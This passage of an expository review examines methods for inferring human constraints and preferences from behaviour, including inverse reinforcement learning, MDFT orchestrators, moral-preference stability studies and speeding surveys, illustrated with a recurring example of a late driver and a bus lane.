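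People with different goals can also avoid the same place, even when no rule forbids it. One commuter may avoid a road because it is slow and another because it is ugly. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents a method, MOCI, that infers demonstrators' objectives together with the constraints they share. In a simulated grid, one type of demonstrator preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, but neither could enter water. MOCI received 20 trajectories that were not labelled by type. It correctly inferred both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked as forbidden some dry squares that neither type had visited.

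MOCI inferred constraints much more accurately than two earlier methods, with a mean squared error of 0.027 compared with 0.25 and 0.36. Separating the two types of demonstrator doesn't seem to explain much of the improvement. Over 50 random datasets, the error was 0.023 when MOCI allowed for two types and 0.027 when it allowed for only one, a small difference compared with the variation between datasets. The method can distinguish a personal preference from a shared prohibition when the two types go to different places, but not when both types avoid the same place for their own reasons. It handles only hard constraints, and the user has to specify the number of types in advance.

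A program can also choose which demonstrations to request. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a program that represents the unknown constraint as a probability distribution over possible boundaries. The program finds a point where the boundary is most uncertain, then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them is likely to touch the boundary there. The demonstrator supplies that path, the program updates the distribution, and the process repeats.

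In three simulated tests with a simple wheeled vehicle, this method correctly classified between 99.6% and 100% of sampled points as safe or unsafe. Choosing starts and goals at random gave between 94.9% and 99.1%. With a simulated quadcopter, this method reached 99.2% and random choice reached 94.2%. The improvement came mostly near the edges of obstacles, where random demonstrations left the most uncertainty.

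Qiu and colleagues give the program the demonstrator's objective and dynamics, and assume that each path is at least locally optimal, meaning no small change would improve it. Their method therefore reduces uncertainty about where a boundary lies, but not about whether the demonstrator saw all the options. The same approach could help with the late driver if the program included inattention as a possible explanation. It might then request trips during the roadworks, when a penalty and inattention predict very different behaviour. A program that included only penalties would request trips that measured the penalty more precisely, even if the driver had no such penalty.

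### From identifying a constraint to endorsing it

Suppose researchers resolved all of these ambiguities and knew that the driver always notices the lane, has accurate beliefs about it and has a penalty equivalent to ten minutes. They still wouldn't know why she has that penalty, though further tests could help. For example, if she uses the lane much more often where she knows there is no camera, fear of a fine probably explains part of the penalty.

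Knowing her motive still wouldn't show that she endorses the constraint. She may stay in the queue because she is embarrassed to leave, and wish she cared less about what strangers think.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra assumption. The "ought" in their comparison is the person's reward function. A program needs an assumption about how the driver makes mistakes to infer the ten-minute penalty. To treat ten minutes as her standard, it also needs the assumption that she would endorse it.

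Asking her could help with both assumptions. She could say, for example, whether her 20 trips in the bus lane were lapses or emergencies. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting people's judgements of themselves, which can change with the order of the questions. Her answer would still be direct evidence of what she accepts, whereas her log is evidence of what she accepts only if she approves of how she drives.

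## How closely do these agents copy human trade-offs?

In a 2022 survey by Loreggia and colleagues, an agent built on a psychological model of choice matched people's pooled answers more closely than an agent that took a weighted average, but the match was still loose. The researchers supplied the goal and the constraints, and asked people only how they would trade one off against the other.

### Three ways to combine a goal with constraints

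An orchestrator is the part of an agent that chooses an action using the probabilities from two policies, one for the objective alone and one that also respects the constraints. Glazier and colleagues compared three orchestrators in 2021, and Loreggia and colleagues examined the same three in 2022.

The greedy orchestrator takes whichever action has the highest probability under either policy. The weighted-average orchestrator mixes the two policies and then picks an action at random from the mixture:

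probability of an action = w₁ × its probability under the objective + w₂ × its probability under the constraints

The third orchestrator uses multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), a psychological model in which attention moves between attributes while preferences accumulate. It uses the same two weights, w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1, but here they are the probabilities of attending to the objective or to the constraints at each moment.

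The three methods can give very different results for the late driver. The policy based on her objective alone gives the bus lane a probability of 88.1%, and the policy with a penalty of 3.39 gives it 20%, which matches the rate in her log. The greedy orchestrator always takes the bus lane, because 88.1% is the highest probability in either policy. With weights of 0.2 for the objective and 0.8 for the constraints, the weighted average takes it on 34% of trips (0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.336). MDFT with the same weights and 25 steps of deliberation takes it on 1 or 2%.

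None of them reproduces her 20%, although the second policy did on its own. That policy already accounts for both the time she saves and the penalty, so adding more weight for the objective counts her hurry twice.

### How MDFT reaches a decision

Glazier et al. and Loreggia et al. both explain MDFT with a student choosing between a salad, a burrito and vegetable pasta. The student first evaluates each meal on taste and health. At each step of deliberation, she attends to only one attribute, taste with probability 0.55 or health with probability 0.45.

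She then contrasts the meals by giving each one a valence, which is its score on the attribute she is attending to minus the average score of the other two. For example, the burrito scores 5 for taste and the other meals score 1 and 2, so its valence is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

| Meal | Taste | Health | Valence when attending to taste | Valence when attending to health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1 | 5 | −2.5 | 3 |
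| Burrito | 5 | 1 | 3.5 | −3 |
| Vegetable pasta | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

The last part of the model is feedback, which carries preferences over from one step to the next:

new preference = 0.9 × old preference − inhibition from similar options + valence

The 0.9 makes older impressions fade. Inhibition subtracts a small fraction of each rival's preference, and the fraction is larger for more similar rivals. It is 4.05% between the salad and the pasta, 0.47% between the burrito and the pasta, and almost zero between the salad and the burrito. A rival with a negative preference slightly raises the preference for similar options instead.

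If the student thinks about taste, then health, then taste again, her preferences develop like this:

| Step | Attention | Salad | Burrito | Vegetable pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Taste | −2.50 | 3.50 | −1.00 |
| 2 | Health | 0.79 | 0.15 | −0.82 |
| 3 | Taste | −1.76 | 3.64 | −1.77 |

The student would choose the salad if she stopped after the second step and the burrito if she stopped after the first or third. Without fading or inhibition, the salad and the burrito would be tied at 0.5 after two steps, so the salad leads mainly because she thought about health more recently. Deliberation ends either after a set number of steps or when one preference reaches a threshold. Her attention moves at random, so she can choose differently on different days.

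The orchestrator chooses among actions instead of meals, and it evaluates them on the objective and the constraints instead of taste and health. The evaluations are the probabilities that the two policies give each action.

### The compromise effect

Both groups of researchers justify using MDFT with the compromise effect. Suppose one of three options lies between the other two, and people are evenly split when offered any two of them. When offered all three, they tend to choose the middle one most often. *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* (Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend, 2001) gives the example of a car that is better made than an economical rival and cheaper to run than a high-quality one.

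The late driver might face a similar choice if she could also cut through a back street where signs discourage through traffic. The table uses the probabilities from the researchers' own example.

| Action | Under the objective | Under the constraints | Weighted average (0.55 and 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the queue | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0.317 |
| Take the back street | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.333 |
| Take the bus lane | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0.350 |

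The weighted average gives the back street exactly 1/3 whatever the weights, because w₁/3 + w₂/3 = 1/3. The other two actions share the remaining 2/3, so at least one of them gets 1/3 or more, and the back street can never be the unique favourite. The greedy orchestrator never picks it either, because the other two actions each reach 1/2 under one of the policies.

The equations in Glazier et al. and Loreggia et al. don't make the middle action the favourite in this example, although both groups argue that MDFT can do so, citing Busemeyer and Diederich's *Survey of decision field theory* (2002). When the driver attends to the objective, the valences of the queue, the back street and the bus lane are −1/4, 0 and 1/4. When she attends to the constraints, they are 1/4, 0 and −1/4. The back street's preference stays at zero while the other two are equal and opposite, so one of them is always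 ahead of it.

The original model by Roe and colleagues also has a noise term, which represents the many minor attributes that briefly catch a person's attention. With noise, the middle option can win. It resembles both extremes, so it inhibits both, while the extremes barely inhibit each other. When noise raises the preference for the middle option, the preferences for both extremes fall, so the middle option tends to lead both at once. A chance rise for one extreme lowers only the middle option, so the other extreme can still win. In one of their calculations, the middle option won 48% of the time and the extremes won 27% and 25%. Without the inhibition, the effect disappears.

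The researchers prove more generally that MDFT can produce patterns of choice that no weighted average can. For the same two policies, this holds even without noise, because no weighted average could reduce the back street's share to zero. They also prove that MDFT can reproduce any pattern of choices if it has as many attributes as there are actions. A good fit would then be little evidence for the model, since it could fit any behaviour. The orchestrator has only two attributes, so it is much easier to prove wrong.

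### Would people endorse a choice that depends on the menu?

Suppose that when the driver can only queue or take the back street, she does each equally often. The city then adds a bus lane that she is not allowed to use, and she starts to prefer the back street to the queue, though neither route has changed. Her choices violate independence from irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an option should not change which of two others a person prefers.

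MDFT also reproduces two other effects of this kind. In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles. For example, if 55% of buyers prefer a high-quality car to an economical one, adding a second high-quality car might split that 55% and leave the economical car in the lead with 45%. In the attraction effect, a new option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes that option more popular. In a calculation by Roe and colleagues, adding an inferior car raised the better car's share from 55% to 65%.

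Someone might reasonably endorse a choice that depends on which other options are available. The driver could learn something from the bus lane, such as how busy the city expects the road to be. She might also think that when a selfish option and a strict one are both available, a moderate one is the decent thing to choose. But new information can't fully explain the compromise effect, which Roe and colleagues note appears even when people see all three options before they compare any two.

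Some evidence also suggests that these effects need not express values. Trueblood et al. (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found the similarity, attraction and compromise effects in a single perceptual task, where people judged what they saw, not what they wanted. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) attributes a broad set of choice patterns to the difficulty of comparing unlike things, such as money and time, and treats them as distortions. On that view, the driver may take the back street because the comparison is hard, and might change her mind if someone showed her what she chose without the bus lane.

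### The Mechanical Turk study

Before testing people, Loreggia and colleagues compared the orchestrators in 100 random simulated grids. At every weight setting, MDFT took shorter paths, broke fewer constraints and accumulated lower penalties than the weighted average. MDFT therefore navigated better, but this comparison did not test whether it navigates as people do.

To compare the agents with people, the researchers recruited 185 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They wrote one question for each of the 81 squares in a nine-by-nine grid and divided the questions into nine surveys. Each question described an intersection with up to eight roads. Each road had two scores, one for being fast but possibly unsafe and one for being safe but possibly slower. Each participant answered nine questions for one dollar, which gave about 21 answers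 per square.

The researchers used the share of participants who chose each road as the probability of the corresponding move. From the start square, they drew one move at a time from these probabilities until they reached the goal. They compared 200 of these "human trajectories" with 200 from each orchestrator except the greedy one, at each setting of the weights.

They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p and q are two sets of probabilities and m is their average, then

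divergence = ½ D(p, m) + ½ D(q, m), where D(p, m) = Σ p log(p / m)

D measures how far each set is from the average of the two. The divergence is 0 when p and q are identical and is largest when they have no outcomes in common. Its largest value is 1 with base-2 logarithms and about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The table shows some values for a driver choosing between two lanes.

| Driver's use of the bus lane | Copy's use of the bus lane | Divergence, base 2 | Divergence, natural log |
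|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.69 |

MDFT was closer to the human trajectories than the weighted average at every setting. Its closest match had a divergence of 0.262, with a weight of 0.2 on the objective and 0.8 on the constraints. Loreggia and colleagues do not state which logarithm they used, so this is either 26% or 38% of the maximum. A grid has many more possible moves than a road with two lanes, so the table is only a rough guide to how large this divergence is. Still, 0.262 seems too large to support their claim that the agent "faithfully" mimics people. When they fitted MDFT to artificial choices generated by weighted averages, the average divergence was 0.024.

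Some of the gap may be sampling error. With 21 answers, a share of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even a perfect model would not match exactly. The researchers could have estimated this error by comparing one half of the participants with the other, but they did not report doing so.

The weighted average was also a weak baseline. Suppose one road scores 70 for both speed and safety and the only other road scores 30 for both. The weighted average takes the worse road 30% of the time, whatever the weights. MDFT, without noise, always takes the better one, as presumably would almost anyone who read the labels. MDFT may therefore have done better because its choices are less random, not because people deliberate as it does. Comparing it with a weighted average that always took its top-scoring action would have been a better test, as would counting how often people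 chose compromise roads.

### What the participants were choosing between

To score the roads for speed and safety, Loreggia and colleagues took each action's probability under the model's two policies and multiplied it by 100, so participants saw the same numbers that the orchestrators used. The study tests how people combine two given scores, but a driver in traffic has to judge for herself how fast and how safe each lane is. She may also care about things that have no score. In *LESS is More* (2020), people navigating a grid were told to keep the path short and avoid an obstacle, but the paper notes that they might also have cared about how close they came to the obstacle or which side they passed it on.

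The safety score is also misleading. It came from the policy for the constrained grid, where each step still loses points and reaching the goal still earns them. A high score therefore meant that a road was a good way to reach the goal given the penalties, not simply that it was safe. Loreggia and colleagues conclude from the 0.8 weight that participants cared much more about driving safely than about reaching the goal no matter what. But someone who always followed the "safe" score would still take a fairly short route to the goal. The weight also depends on the penalty of 50 that the researchers chose for each violation, so it is weak evidence of how strict people's own constraints are.

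No participant travelled any of the human trajectories. Each one combines answers from different people, so it can show behaviour that none of them would. Suppose a route has ten intersections, and half of the participants always choose the safe road while the other half always choose the fast one. Every real journey would stick to one kind of road. If the researchers drew each move from the pooled answers, only about one journey in 500 would do so. An agent that matched the pooled journeys would therefore switch between safe and fast roads on almost every trip, which no participant would do.

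The study also did not test constraint inference on people. The researchers set the constraints themselves instead of learning them with MESC-IRL, and directly calculated the best policy under those constraints. They estimated only the pair of weights from participants' answers, and reported the match for the best pair on those same answers. MDFT did better at every setting, so reusing the answers doesn't explain its advantage, but its accuracy on a new grid or with new participants is unknown.

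So the study gives some support for using MDFT to predict how a group will trade off two displayed scores. It offers no evidence on whether MDFT can predict what one person is about to do on a real road, which an agent that alerts drivers would need to do. Participants also weren't asked whether they approved of the roads they chose, or shown a complete path to accept or reject.

Some of the same researchers built an agent that chooses between a fast method based on past journeys and a slow one that runs MDFT (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022, *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*). They judged how human-like its paths were by comparing them with paths generated by MDFT. If MDFT is a poor model of people, an agent could do well on that test and still not behave like a person.

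*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* reports the moral judgements of 301 participants (407 were recruited, but the rest failed an attention check) on whether it was acceptable to cut in line in 25 scenarios at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. Approval varied by degrees across scenarios, which a flat rule against cutting in line would not predict. Participants were less likely to approve when they expected worse results if everyone in that situation did the same. Half of them assessed these consequences before giving their judgements and half afterwards, and the researchers detected no effect of the order in any scenario.

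Those participants judged other people's conduct, and the Mechanical Turk participants made choices, but neither group did both. To find out whether copying the late driver's behaviour also copies her standards, researchers would need to know which lane she took and whether she thinks she should have taken it.

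## What is learned when people answer the same question differently?

When a person answers the same question differently on different days, a program can learn how often she gives each answer but not why her answer changed. She may find the options nearly equal, have made a mistake, or have changed her mind. Asking the late driver whether she should have taken the bus lane may therefore not settle the question, because she could say no on Monday and yes on Thursday.

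### The same six questions for two weeks

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such changes happen. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and invited them to complete ten sessions of 60 questions each over two weeks. In most questions, participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the second study, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, years on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents.

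Six of the questions appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers designed three of them to be easy and three to divide people. They changed the order of the patients and features so that participants would be less likely to recognise the repeated questions. The results cover the participants who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

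Response stability is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer. The table shows the averages for the second study.

| Repeated question | Answers choosing patient A | Response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy 3 | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

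In the first study, only one question divided people, and its average stability was 89.7%. So on controversial questions, people departed from their usual answer about 10 to 14% of the time, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%. The stability score also makes people look more consistent than they are. Someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

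Individuals varied a great deal in how consistently they answered. On the controversial question in the first study, 12 of the 19 participants gave the same answer every time, while four gave their usual answer only 60 to 70% of the time.

### Hard questions, not hasty answers

Carelessness doesn't explain these changes in answers well. In the second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On the most evenly divided question, those departures took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for usual answers. Excluding quick answers didn't make people's choices more stable. Accidental selections were probably also rare, since when asked to confirm their choice, people went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

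The number of differing features did not explain the controversial pairs' lower stability either. One easy pair differed on five features, as all three controversial pairs did, yet its stability was 99.0%.

The closeness of a decision did predict how stable people's answers were. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers. The model weights each feature, adds up the weights to score each patient, and treats the gap between two patients' scores as the log odds of choosing one over the other. On the controversial questions, people with a larger gap were more stable (a correlation of 0.43). This estimate is slightly circular because the fitting included the repeated questions, and changing one's answer to a question tends to shrink the gap.

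In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by estimating the gap only from the other questions. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answers 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question, and again did so more often when the gap was small.

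This makes a constraint harder to learn. A driver with a ten-minute penalty will probably refuse a lane that saves two minutes and accept one that saves forty, whichever day she is asked. Only her answers about savings near ten minutes show how large her penalty is, and those are the most likely to change.

### Did people change how they decide?

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs. Models trained on about 60 answers each would disagree on some pairs even if the person were perfectly consistent. To estimate how many, the researchers simulated a participant who always followed fixed rules, and models of that participant's sessions agreed on 88.6% of pairs.

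They take the nine-point difference as evidence that people changed how they decided from one session to the next. But the invented participant never made an error. A real person with fixed rules who sometimes made errors would also score below 88.6%, so the difference doesn't show that anyone's rules changed.

They were also surprised that models of different people agreed almost as often, on 73.4% of pairs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, and more data makes a model more reliable. The figures therefore probably understate how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

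*Moral Change or Noise?* offers better evidence of real change. Models of the same person agreed less when more time had passed between sessions, which independent errors wouldn't explain. The correlation was weak (−0.12), and the study lasted at most two weeks. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been getting tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. An agent should arguably ignore the change if it came from fatigue and follow it if the person had worked out what mattered, but the choices look the same in both cases.

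### What people said when they explained their answers

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States about their reasons for choosing who should receive a kidney. Each person compared three pairs of patients, two of which came from the earlier work by Boerstler and colleagues, where people had often changed their answers.

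Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weight can't express. One treated having one child the same as having two, because losing a parent is terrible in either case. A model with a fixed weight per child would predict that this person prefers the patient with two, no matter how many answers it learned from. Another participant looked first at how many years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if the gains were close. In hard cases, some people decided based on a single feature, while others awarded points to each patient.

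Four of the 20 people changed an opinion while explaining it. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some said more information might change their minds.

In a survey, a revised opinion would look the same as a careless mistake. These interviews suggest that some of the inconsistency in the larger studies came from people working out what they thought. They can't show how much, because the sample was small, the reasons people gave may not be what changed their answers, and a view formed during one conversation may not last.

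### Three drivers with the same answers

Suppose a survey asks the late driver 100 times whether she would wait in the queue or take the bus lane to save six minutes, and she says she would wait 86 times. With two options, MESC-IRL and the Bradley-Terry model both work from the log odds of her answers. On the earlier scale, where one unit of reward is three minutes, her penalty is

p = 2 + ln(0.86/0.14) ≈ 3.82

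or about 11.4 minutes. The table shows three drivers who would all give those answers, and how often each would choose the bus lane if the survey continued.

| Driver | Lane saves 6 minutes | Lane saves 18 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the rule against the time and finds it fairly close | 14% | 90% |
| Would never use the lane, but answers wrongly 14% of the time | 14% | 14% |
| Said "wait" 86 times, then changed her mind for good | 100% | 100% |

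The standard model predicts the first row for all three drivers because it has no term for errors unrelated to the size of the saving and ignores the order of the answers. The second driver holds a hard constraint that the program would record as a soft one. The third no longer holds any constraint that would keep her out of the lane when using it saves six minutes, so a prompt based on her old answers would support a rule she has given up.

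Other methods can make a similar mistake. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) assumes that demonstrators act optimally, and conjectures that if they don't, the method will find different constraints under which their behaviour is optimal. The method would then treat a demonstrator's lapse as intended.

### How much does it help to ask again?

If a driver gives her usual answer 86% of the time and her answers are independent, the majority of three answers will match her usual one 94.7% of the time (0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14). With five answers, the figure is 97.8%.

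Those figures are for one person with a stability of 86%, not for a group with that average. Suppose 72% of people always give the same answer and the other 28% toss a coin. The average is still 86%, but taking the majority of three answers gains nothing, because the first group is already consistent and the second has no usual answer to find. The participants in the kidney studies fell between these two cases. If a driver has changed her mind, the majority of her past answers can also be a worse guide than her latest one.

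Asking again also helps show which kind of driver she is. If her answers are independent with a stability of 86%, any two of them will match about 76% of the time. If they match that often within a session but only 60% of the time when they are a week apart, independent error does not explain the difference. Her view may have changed, or only her mood. The second study by Boerstler and colleagues repeated questions both within and between sessions, but the paper combines the two in a single stability figure for each question. The survey could separate the first driver from the second by offering a larger saving.

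### Can a model be better than the person it copies?

Inconsistency may matter less than it seems, because a model can average some of it away. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) sets out the conditions under which a mathematical model of a clinician's diagnostic judgements predicts more accurately than the clinician. The model captures the weight the clinician usually gives to each cue and applies those weights consistently, even when the clinician would have been tired or distracted. This technique is now called judgemental bootstrapping.

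In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes classes linear models that imitate a judge as "improper" because their weights aren't chosen to best fit the outcome. He argues that they can still predict the outcome better than intuition.

This is a good argument for an agent that alerts people to slips. If the late driver would endorse a ten-minute penalty and usually drives accordingly, a program that correctly inferred that penalty would represent her standard better than her driving does on mornings when she loses her temper.

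The argument depends on the errors being random. One can think of each answer as having three parts:

answer = what she would endorse + consistent error + random error

Suppose she would endorse ten minutes on reflection, but her answers average six because she never thinks about the passengers on the bus behind her. Her answers also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of three minutes. If a program averages 100 independent answers, the random error shrinks to about 0.3 minutes and the estimate settles near six. The program would be more consistent than she is, but its estimate would still be about four minutes too low, because that error was in every answer. Averaging also wouldn't remove a prejudice that affects all of a person's judgements.

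Researchers can also check some predictions against what happens later. In Dawes's example of predicting a student's grade average, they can look up the actual average and see whether the judge or the model came closer. But no later event will show which patient should have received the kidney, or how many minutes the bus-lane rule is worth to the driver. Without a separate measure of what she endorses, no one can tell whether the model has improved on her judgment or just removed her second thoughts.

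### When different people hold different constraints

Averaging across people can also make disagreement look like indifference. On the most evenly divided kidney question, participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time, so pooling their answers would suggest that they hardly minded who got the kidney. Yet the average participant gave the same answer 86.4% of the time. If everyone had been equally consistent, about 54% of them would have usually chosen patient A and 46% patient B. The researchers had to ask each person repeatedly to see that these were two groups with fairly settled, opposite views.

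The same thing can happen with driving logs. Suppose 80 drivers never use the bus lane, 20 always do, and a program sees one trip from each. Because 20% of the logged trips use the lane, MESC-IRL gives it a penalty of 3.39, equivalent to ten minutes of travel time, though none of the drivers has that penalty. On the road where the lane saves 18 minutes, the pooled model predicts that 93% of drivers will take it, but only 20% would.

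The method in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* can't impose a hard constraint against a state that even one demonstrator visited, so pooling people's constraints would produce the rule of the most permissive person in the log.

The method mentioned earlier, which infers a separate constraint for each group of demonstrators, avoids both problems when it sorts the demonstrations correctly. Qiao, Liu and colleagues present it in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*. Liu and colleagues write that it first learns which states and actions are typical of each group, then assigns each trajectory to the group most likely to have produced it.

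However, the method groups trajectories rather than people. If one driver waits on 86 trips and takes the lane on 14, and the log doesn't record who was driving, the method could split her trips into two groups, as if they came from two consistent drivers. Labelling trips by driver would prevent this and let researchers distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person.

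Sorting also works only when the groups behave differently enough. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, study the related problem of inferring several reward functions from unlabelled demonstrations. They show that grouping the demonstrations at the start gives a nearly optimal set of rewards if the types of behaviour are distinct enough. Drivers with penalties of nine and eleven minutes would behave alike on most roads, so it would be hard to tell them apart without data from a road where the lane saved about ten minutes.

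Training a separate model for each person avoids pooling people's answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, individual models made fewer errors than a language model trained on everyone's answers, though the comparison also involved different kinds of model. The individual models were much less accurate for some people than for others. One kind had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and session models were both relatively unstable than for those stable on both measures.

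## Do learned constraints preserve violations and prejudices that people reject?

Learned constraints preserve violations and prejudices that appear regularly in people's behaviour. A program that fits penalties to behaviour gives a small penalty to anything people often do, even if they disapprove of it, and a large one to anything they usually avoid, even if they avoid it out of prejudice. Averaging over many observations reduces random errors but doesn't remove the effect of habits.

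### What drivers do and what they disapprove of

Speeding is a useful test because surveys cover both conduct and attitudes. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports an annual survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity. Of the 2,699 drivers surveyed in summer 2025, 48% said they had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway in the previous 30 days, and 83% believed that people important to them would disapprove of it. These figures add up to 131%, so at least about 31% of drivers must have reported speeding while expecting disapproval.

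The 83% reflects the injunctive norm that drivers perceive, not their own disapproval of speeding, which the survey didn't measure. The closest question was about danger, and 48% rated this kind of speeding very or extremely dangerous, compared with 78% for running a red light.

In *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026) asked 16,598 American drivers about several speeds on the same roads. The table shows the average answers for highways with a 70 mph limit.

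| | Rural highway | Urban highway |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which a driver is "speeding" | 80 mph | 78 mph |
| Speed at which police would stop a driver | 81 mph | 80 mph |
| Speed at which driving is "dangerous" | 88 mph | 85 mph |

About a third of respondents considered 75 mph to be speeding on these roads, and 49% agreed that going a little over the limit "isn't really" speeding. Many people who drive at 75 mph are therefore breaking the law without breaking a rule they accept. That is less likely at 85 mph, which 94% considered speeding on a rural highway.

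But drivers don't seem to want the limit raised to the speed they tolerate. Before telling respondents the real limits, the researchers showed them pictures of each road and asked them to guess the limit and say what they would set it at. On highways, the average preferred limit was only three or four mph above the average guess. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that the pictures may be why both averages were below 70 mph, so the difference between them is more informative than either average.

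### Learning a speed limit from people who speed

Suppose a program has a log of 100 trips along a 20-mile stretch of highway with a 70 mph limit, and the drivers choose between three speeds. As before, one unit of reward is worth three minutes. If the penalty for driving at 70 mph is zero, the penalty for a higher speed is

penalty = units of time saved − ln(trips at that speed / trips at 70 mph)

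| Speed | Journey time | Trips | Fitted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 mph | 17.1 minutes | 33 | 0 |
| 80 mph | 15.0 minutes | 66 | 0.02, or about 4 seconds |
| 90 mph | 13.3 minutes | 1 | 4.77, or about 14 minutes |

The program has learned to put almost no penalty on driving at 80 mph and to nearly forbid driving at 90 mph. This describes well how these people drive, but the implied limit is the speed they tolerate, not the 70 mph on the sign. A hard-constraint method would also allow 80 mph, because trips at that speed appear in the log.

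The log wouldn't show why drivers go no faster than 80 mph either. In the survey, the speed at which people expected police to act was within two mph of the speed they called speeding. When asked what keeps them from exceeding the limit, 79% mentioned tickets and 35% said speeding isn't the right thing to do. If police became stricter, the learned limit would probably fall, even if nobody's view of speeding had changed.

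### What the highway benchmark tested

No test on real drivers has yet shown that learned constraints preserve violations people reject, because the main highway test doesn't use real people's driving as demonstrations. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers follow, so researchers would have nothing to check a learned constraint against.

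The researchers instead used 3,041 short scenes from the recordings of German traffic to train a program to obey either the speed limit of 40 metres per second (about 89 mph) or the 20-metre gap. They chose these limits themselves after comparing them with other candidates, and they checked that a program without the constraint tended to break it to earn more reward. They then used the trained program to produce demonstrations and discarded any that broke the constraint.

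Four inference methods learned constraints from the remaining demonstrations. To score each method, the researchers trained a new driving policy under the learned constraint and measured how often it broke the real one. The policies broke the speed limit on 14 to 33% of runs and the distance limit on 19 to 41%. The lowest figure in each range came from a method whose policy earned much less reward than the other three, so it avoided violations partly by driving badly. So the methods recovered the limits only roughly, even though the demonstrations never broke them.

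In a separate experiment with simulated robots, the researchers added random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. As the share rose, the learned policies broke the constraint more often. The most robust method, which uses the maximum-entropy model, also did much worse at 80%.

These violations are more like misreading a road sign than speeding, because random actions break a constraint regardless of what the demonstrator gains, whereas people speed to save time. A program might learn to discount violations that serve no purpose, but violations that bring a reward match the behavior expected if the constraint were weak or absent.

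### Judging a fact and judging a violation

A designer could avoid learning from habits by having people label facts, such as whether a car is tailgating, and then applying the rule automatically. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that this causes a different kind of error.

The researchers wrote four fictional codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. For example, the meal code prohibited high sugar content. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts and recruited two groups of participants through Mechanical Turk. One group never saw the code and only reported whether each feature was present. If a participant reported any of the three, the researchers counted that as a violation. The other group read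 the code, decided whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their decision. Twenty people in each group labelled each item.

People who judged directly whether an item broke the rule found fewer violations than people who judged whether it had the features the rule prohibits, even though an item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of those features. The average absolute gap was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. These averages include items on which nearly everyone agreed, and the gap was larger where people disagreed about the facts. For meals, the two groups differed significantly on 38% of all items and on 63% of the contentious ones.

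The researchers also explained the labels' purpose to a third group, for example that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school. The gap remained, so a lack of context doesn't fully explain it. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone.

The researchers also tested models against people's direct judgements. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate than models trained on direct judgements, and more likely to report violations that people did not see. On average, accuracy fell by as much as it did when 20 to 40% of the training labels were made noisy, or when at least half of the data was removed. For the forum comments, replacing factual labels with direct judgements improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model and keeping the factual labels improved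 accuracy by 2.1%.

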